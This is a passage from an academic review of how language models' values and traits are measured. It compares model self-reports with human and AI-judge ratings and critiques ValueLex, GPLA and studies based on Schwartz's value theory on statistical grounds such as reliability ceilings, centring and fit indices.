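Of the 300 questionnaire items, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras used only the statements for the factor analysis and kept 100 of them, grouped into five factors. The factors barely changed when Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, and removing any one developer's models left at least 90 of the 100 items on their original factor.

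To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 replies in total. Three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the replies on the same five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. The 151 human raters rated a sample of 300 replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

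| Trait | High scorers | Self-report and humans | Self-report and AI judges | Humans and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stay in scope, withhold judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
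| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The models' self-descriptions and the human ratings differed most clearly on guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the human raters put it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations below average, while the raters put it slightly above.

Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of their disagreement with the models' self-reports. Two measures can correlate only up to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Verbosity this ceiling was .56, and the observed correlation was .40, or 71% of the maximum. For Guardedness the ceiling was .78, and the observed correlation was slightly negative. Contreras also compared self-reports with simple counts that require no raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the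 number of words in a model's replies.

With only 25 models, the margin of error on a single correlation is about ±.4, so the average correlation is more informative than the one for any single trait. The questionnaire's two formats also disagreed, with an average correlation of −.07 between scores from the statements and scores from the scenarios on the same topics. Part of the gap between self-description and behaviour may therefore come from the difference between answering a survey and chatting with a user.

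Responsiveness raises a separate question about AI judges, because self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. If one shared trait explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about .32. The observed value is lower, but with so few models the difference could be chance. Comparing .53 with .18 directly gives p = .04, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of five traits. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, after correcting a scoring error that had made the evidence look stronger in an earlier version. Length and formatting don't explain the pattern, since controlling for them raised the correlation between self-reports and the AI judges' ratings from .53 to .67.

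Contreras's factors were reliable but almost useless for predicting how people would rate a model, so the ValueLex word lists could also have a tidy structure without being accurate. The comparison is loose, though, because Contreras asked models to rate their habits on a scale, while Biedma and colleagues asked them to name values.

Contreras's correlations also concern differences between models. If every model lists honesty and all are about equally honest, the lists are accurate for models as a group, but self-report and behaviour would hardly correlate across models. The finding therefore casts more doubt on ValueLex's claims about individual models than on its general vocabulary, much of which also appears in Claude's real conversations. To the extent that sentence completions are self-descriptions, Baichuan's leaning towards Integrity might reveal very little about how it behaves.

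The results for AI judges bear more directly on GPT-4's role in ValueLex. AI judges and people agreed fairly well about Guardedness, which has concrete signs, and poorly about Deference, whose signs depend on interpretation. Integrity is probably more like Deference, so a single kappa of 0.8 for all dimensions is not very reassuring. Judges and models may also have learned the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like. If a model completes "My duty is..." with a promise to provide accurate information, GPT-4 will probably give it a high mark for Competence, and so would most people, but someone would still have to check the model's answers to find out whether they are accurate.

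## Correlations between values: do models differ from humans?

A value system includes how values relate to each other as well as how important each one is. Biedma and colleagues find partial matches between their three dimensions and Schwartz's ten values, but they deny that the dimensions oppose one another the way his values do in his circular model.

| ValueLex dimension | Related values in Schwartz's theory |
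|---|---|
| Competence | Achievement, Power |
| Character | Benevolence, Universalism |
| Integrity | Conformity, Tradition, Security |

They think Integrity only resembles its three counterparts, because it is mostly about professional and ethical standards. They also scored GPT-4, Mistral Large and the largest LLaMA 2 chat model on Schwartz's values and the five moral foundations. Care and fairness had parallels in the ValueLex dimensions, while hedonism, tradition, sanctity and loyalty seemed to matter little to the models. They attribute this to the models' lack of lived experience and of cultural, religious or personal beliefs. Tradition fits this account awkwardly, since they also list it as a value that Integrity resembles.

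Biedma and colleagues' strongest claim is that the value dimensions of models "do not inherently conflict". In people, Achievement may conflict with Benevolence, for example when someone neglects friends to get ahead. They argue that Competence and Character don't conflict in models because a model has no personal motives or social life, and only its architecture and training data influence it.

This explanation is incomplete, because values can also conflict when a single act can't serve both. A model with no ambitions still has to decide what to tell a user whose novel is dull, and the most accurate reply isn't the kindest. The axis from warmth to rigour that Anthropic's researchers found in real conversations closely resembles an opposition between Character and Competence, though it accounts for little of the variation. Learning from human text is also no reason to expect a model's values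 to be in harmony, since that text is full of human conflicts.

Some ValueLex results also fit the claim poorly. Model size had opposite effects on Self-Competent and the other subdimensions, which Biedma and colleagues themselves describe as a possible "trade-off in value priorities".

### Words listed together

The ValueLex dimensions started from the words that models list together, but lists are a poor test of conflict because a respondent can name two values without choosing between them. Someone can name both "career" and "family" even if one regularly takes time from the other. Lists can also miss that two values go together. A respondent who has written "fairness" may leave out "justice" because it seems repetitive, though few people value one without the other. Psychologists avoid both problems by measuring how strongly each respondent holds each value and correlating those strengths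 across respondents.

Ye and colleagues tested the co-occurrence method on the ValueLex data. They used embeddings to match each word to the most similar of Schwartz's values, then calculated how often words for each pair of values appeared together. The result for Power and Achievement, which are neighbours on the circle, fit Schwartz's theory, but the results for most other pairs contradicted it. Ye and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence doesn't necessarily reflect a true correlation between values.

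Not finding Schwartz's circle counts against the method only if models share the human value structure, and Biedma and colleagues say models don't. Running the same analysis on lists written by people would help test the method, because if it missed the circle there too, the problem would lie in the method.

The re-analysis has weaknesses of its own. Ye and colleagues had found no close match for Achievement in the ValueLex lists, so by their own standard, the words that represent it in the re-analysis are poor matches. They also rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Their chart can therefore show that one pair of values is less closely associated than another, but not that two values oppose each other.

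### Raw and centred scores

The sentence-completion test gives each model a score on every dimension, so its results could in principle reveal conflict. But raw scores can hide it. Suppose three models have these scores on three values:

| Model | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Average | Value 1 minus average | Value 2 minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .70 | .80 | .80 | +.10 | −.10 |
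| B | .70 | .60 | .65 | .65 | +.05 | −.05 |
| C | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | 0 | 0 |

The raw scores on the first two values correlate at +1, because model A scores high on everything and model C doesn't. Subtracting each model's own average, which researchers call centring, changes the correlation to −1. The higher a model scores on the first value relative to its own average, the lower its relative score on the second. Schwartz's theory is about relative priorities, so he centres each person's ratings.

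The ValueLex scores need centring because aligned models scored higher than base models on all six subdimensions, which raises the raw correlations whether or not the models' priorities conflict. Biedma and colleagues do not mention centring.

However, centring forces each respondent's scores to add up to zero, so a high score on one value requires lower scores elsewhere. If k values vary equally, the average correlation between them after centring is exactly −1/(k − 1). This is −.11 for Schwartz's ten values, −.20 for the six ValueLex subdimensions and −.50 for the three dimensions. Centring the three dimensions would therefore make even unrelated values look opposed. Their correlations would have to fall clearly below −.50 to show real conflict, and the −1 in the example is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks.

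### When models answer like people

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) looked for Schwartz's structure in six models from the GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Gemma families. They used a 57-item version of his questionnaire that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. One prompt contained only the instructions, and in the other four the researchers told the model to answer as a particular kind of person.

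The researchers mapped the correlations from each set of answers, placing closely correlated values near each other. They then aligned each map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A lower total means a more human-like structure.

| The model answers as | Difference from the human map |
|---|---|
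| Itself, with no added description | .42–.92 |
| Someone with a given name | .12–.71 |
| Someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | .15–.75 |
| A character it has invented | .22–.58 |
| Someone who holds a given value | .10–.23 |

Naming a value in the prompt, such as "obeying all rules and laws", gave the best match in almost every case. The model rated the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle a little lower, and values on the opposite side lowest. A model told to value obedience therefore tended to rate self-direction low, even though the prompt didn't mention it.

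With no added description, the models gave nearly the same answers every time. Correlations between scores that barely vary are mostly noise, so the poor match may only show that 300 runs of one model are not a population, a problem that also affects ValueLex's respondents. The poor match doesn't show that the models' values are free of conflict. The models' priorities in this condition could also be strange. GPT-4 ranked following rules first and caring for those close to it 18th, while people on average rank following rules 16th and caring for those close to them first.

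Rozen and colleagues interpret the human-like correlations as a sign that models implicitly understand how human values fit together. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it how a model's own values fit together, if it has any. The same model can play a traditionalist and a thrill-seeker within a minute, and each role will have a coherent set of human priorities.

### GPLA: a circle of five factors

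The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, or GPLA, is the main attempt to improve on ValueLex. Ye and colleagues designed it to infer values from what models write about other things. It has five steps:

1. A language model extracts short statements that reflect values from a collection of model-written text.
2. Another model, Kaleido, names the values behind each statement. Together with the ValueLex words, this gave 1,183 distinct values.
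3. The researchers remove near-duplicates and keep the more frequent of two similar values, which left 123.
4. Each of the 693 subjects (33 models with 21 prompts each) answers 123 requests for advice, one written for each value, and a model rates all the answers for all the values. The rating method comes from Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*.
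5. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, groups the values by their correlations across subjects.

Ye and colleagues kept five factors and dropped values that didn't clearly fit any of them. In the table, alpha is Cronbach's alpha, and the last column gives each factor's strongest correlation with one of Schwartz's values.

| Factor | Number of values | Highest loadings | Alpha | Strongest link to Schwartz |
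|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | .96 | Benevolence, .65 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | .92 | Security, −.78 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | .84 | Security, .62 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | .76 | Achievement, .66 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence, logic | .72 | Universalism, .47 |

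All five factors have an alpha above the usual minimum of .7. But alpha rises with the number of items, so the differences between factors mean little. The alphas imply an average correlation of about .34 among the 43 values in Social Responsibility and about .39 among the four in Rationality.

Ye and colleagues' Social Responsibility includes accuracy, knowledge, empathy, justice and transparency, which ValueLex divides among Competence, Character and Integrity. This supports the claim that the three dimensions don't conflict, but it also weakens the case for separating them. Some of the overlap may arise because models score high on anything socially approved, since Ye and colleagues don't mention centring the scores either.

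Some values do conflict in results from outside ValueLex. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with Risk-Taking, and a statistical test for circular structure placed Risk-Taking opposite Rule-Following. The ValueLex sample words include nothing like adventure or boldness, so its dimensions might seem compatible only because opposing values are missing.

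But the prompts could have created the circle. In 20 of the 21 prompts, Ye and colleagues steered the model towards a particular value, using wording from Rozen's team. When that team tested six models, scores in five of them fell roughly along a cosine curve as values got further around the circle from the named one. If the named values were evenly spaced around the circle and every score followed such a curve exactly, two values separated by an angle d would correlate at cos d across the prompts, which is .81 for neighbours 36 degrees apart, 0 at 90 degrees and −1 for opposites. The analysis would then find a perfect circle even if the models showed no such structure by default.

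Ye and colleagues reply that favouring one value doesn't bias the relations between values, but the results from Rozen's team contradict this. Ye and colleagues also describe the correlations between their factors and Schwartz's values as weak to moderate, although Risk-Taking correlates at −.78 with Security and −.72 with Conformity. Their better argument is that people often give models roles, which justifies studying models in roles, but the result is then about those roles. A cleaner test would use only the 33 models with the default prompt. These are too few to analyse 123 values, but enough to estimate roughly how the five factors correlate.

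### Does GPLA fit better?

Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's four higher-order groups and his ten values. They fitted each system to the subjects' value scores and used it to predict which of two models was safer.

| Measure | GPLA (5) | Schwartz (4) | Schwartz (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | .68 | .56 | .23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | .12 | .10 | .11 |
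| Accuracy of safety prediction | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The comparative fit index takes a baseline in which no values correlate and measures the share of its misfit that a proposed structure removes. GPLA removes 68%, and Schwartz's systems remove less. Researchers usually want at least 90%, so all three fit poorly. RMSEA, which measures the misfit that remains after allowing for a structure's complexity, should normally be below about .08. All three systems exceed that, and GPLA's RMSEA is the highest.

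The comparison also favoured GPLA. Ye and colleagues sensibly tested their factors on held-out data, but they had already selected the values that loaded clearly on those factors. An embedding model then sorted the same values into Schwartz's categories by meaning.

For the safety test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' value scores and on safety ratings from SALAD-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPLA's six-point lead over the four Schwartz groups is small compared with the margins. The ten Schwartz values did worse than the four groups that summarise them, even though the ten contain at least as much information. The classifier probably did better with fewer scores because there were so few models to train it on. The researchers also measured the values in replies to SALAD-Bench prompts, so the value scores and safety ratings come close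 to measuring the same behaviour.

Neither test included ValueLex. GPLA may therefore describe models better than Schwartz's theory does, but no better than ValueLex's dimensions of Competence, Character and Integrity. Scoring the same answers on the six ValueLex subdimensions would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Models and people in one value space

The largest comparison with people, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), examines where models' values lie, not how they correlate. It put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models, each in 625 situations that varied in features such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. It then converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

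The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Of 21 models that the researchers examined closely, 11 varied less across their answers than the people of any country varied among themselves. Few people have scores like the models', which supports the description "non-human" in one sense. But values can conflict or agree at any position in the space, so the result neither supports nor undermines the no-conflict claim. Tight clustering also makes correlations across models harder to estimate.

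The scoring raises doubts about the positions themselves. Five language models assigned the survey questions to values. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to Stimulation and Conformity, although Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, is the more obvious choice. The researchers don't describe any centring, and about a quarter of their human respondents belong to a type that scores low on all ten values. Centred scores can't all be low, so this group may include many people who avoid the top of the scale. Some of the models' distance from humans could come from a tendency to choose high ratings.

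One experiment in *Do LLMs Have Values?* bears on conflict between values. The researchers used prompts to raise or lower a single value in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B. Qwen's score for Power, for example, rose from .44 to .85, while its other scores changed little. According to Schwartz's circle, Universalism and Benevolence should have fallen as Power rose. This result fits the claim of Biedma and colleagues better than the results from Rozen and colleagues do. The scoring could explain part of the difference, because without centring, a rise in one value doesn't have to lower any other. The prompts also had different aims. Rozen's team asked for a whole person with a given value, and the models supplied the rest of the personality, whereas the later researchers wanted to change one score without changing the others.
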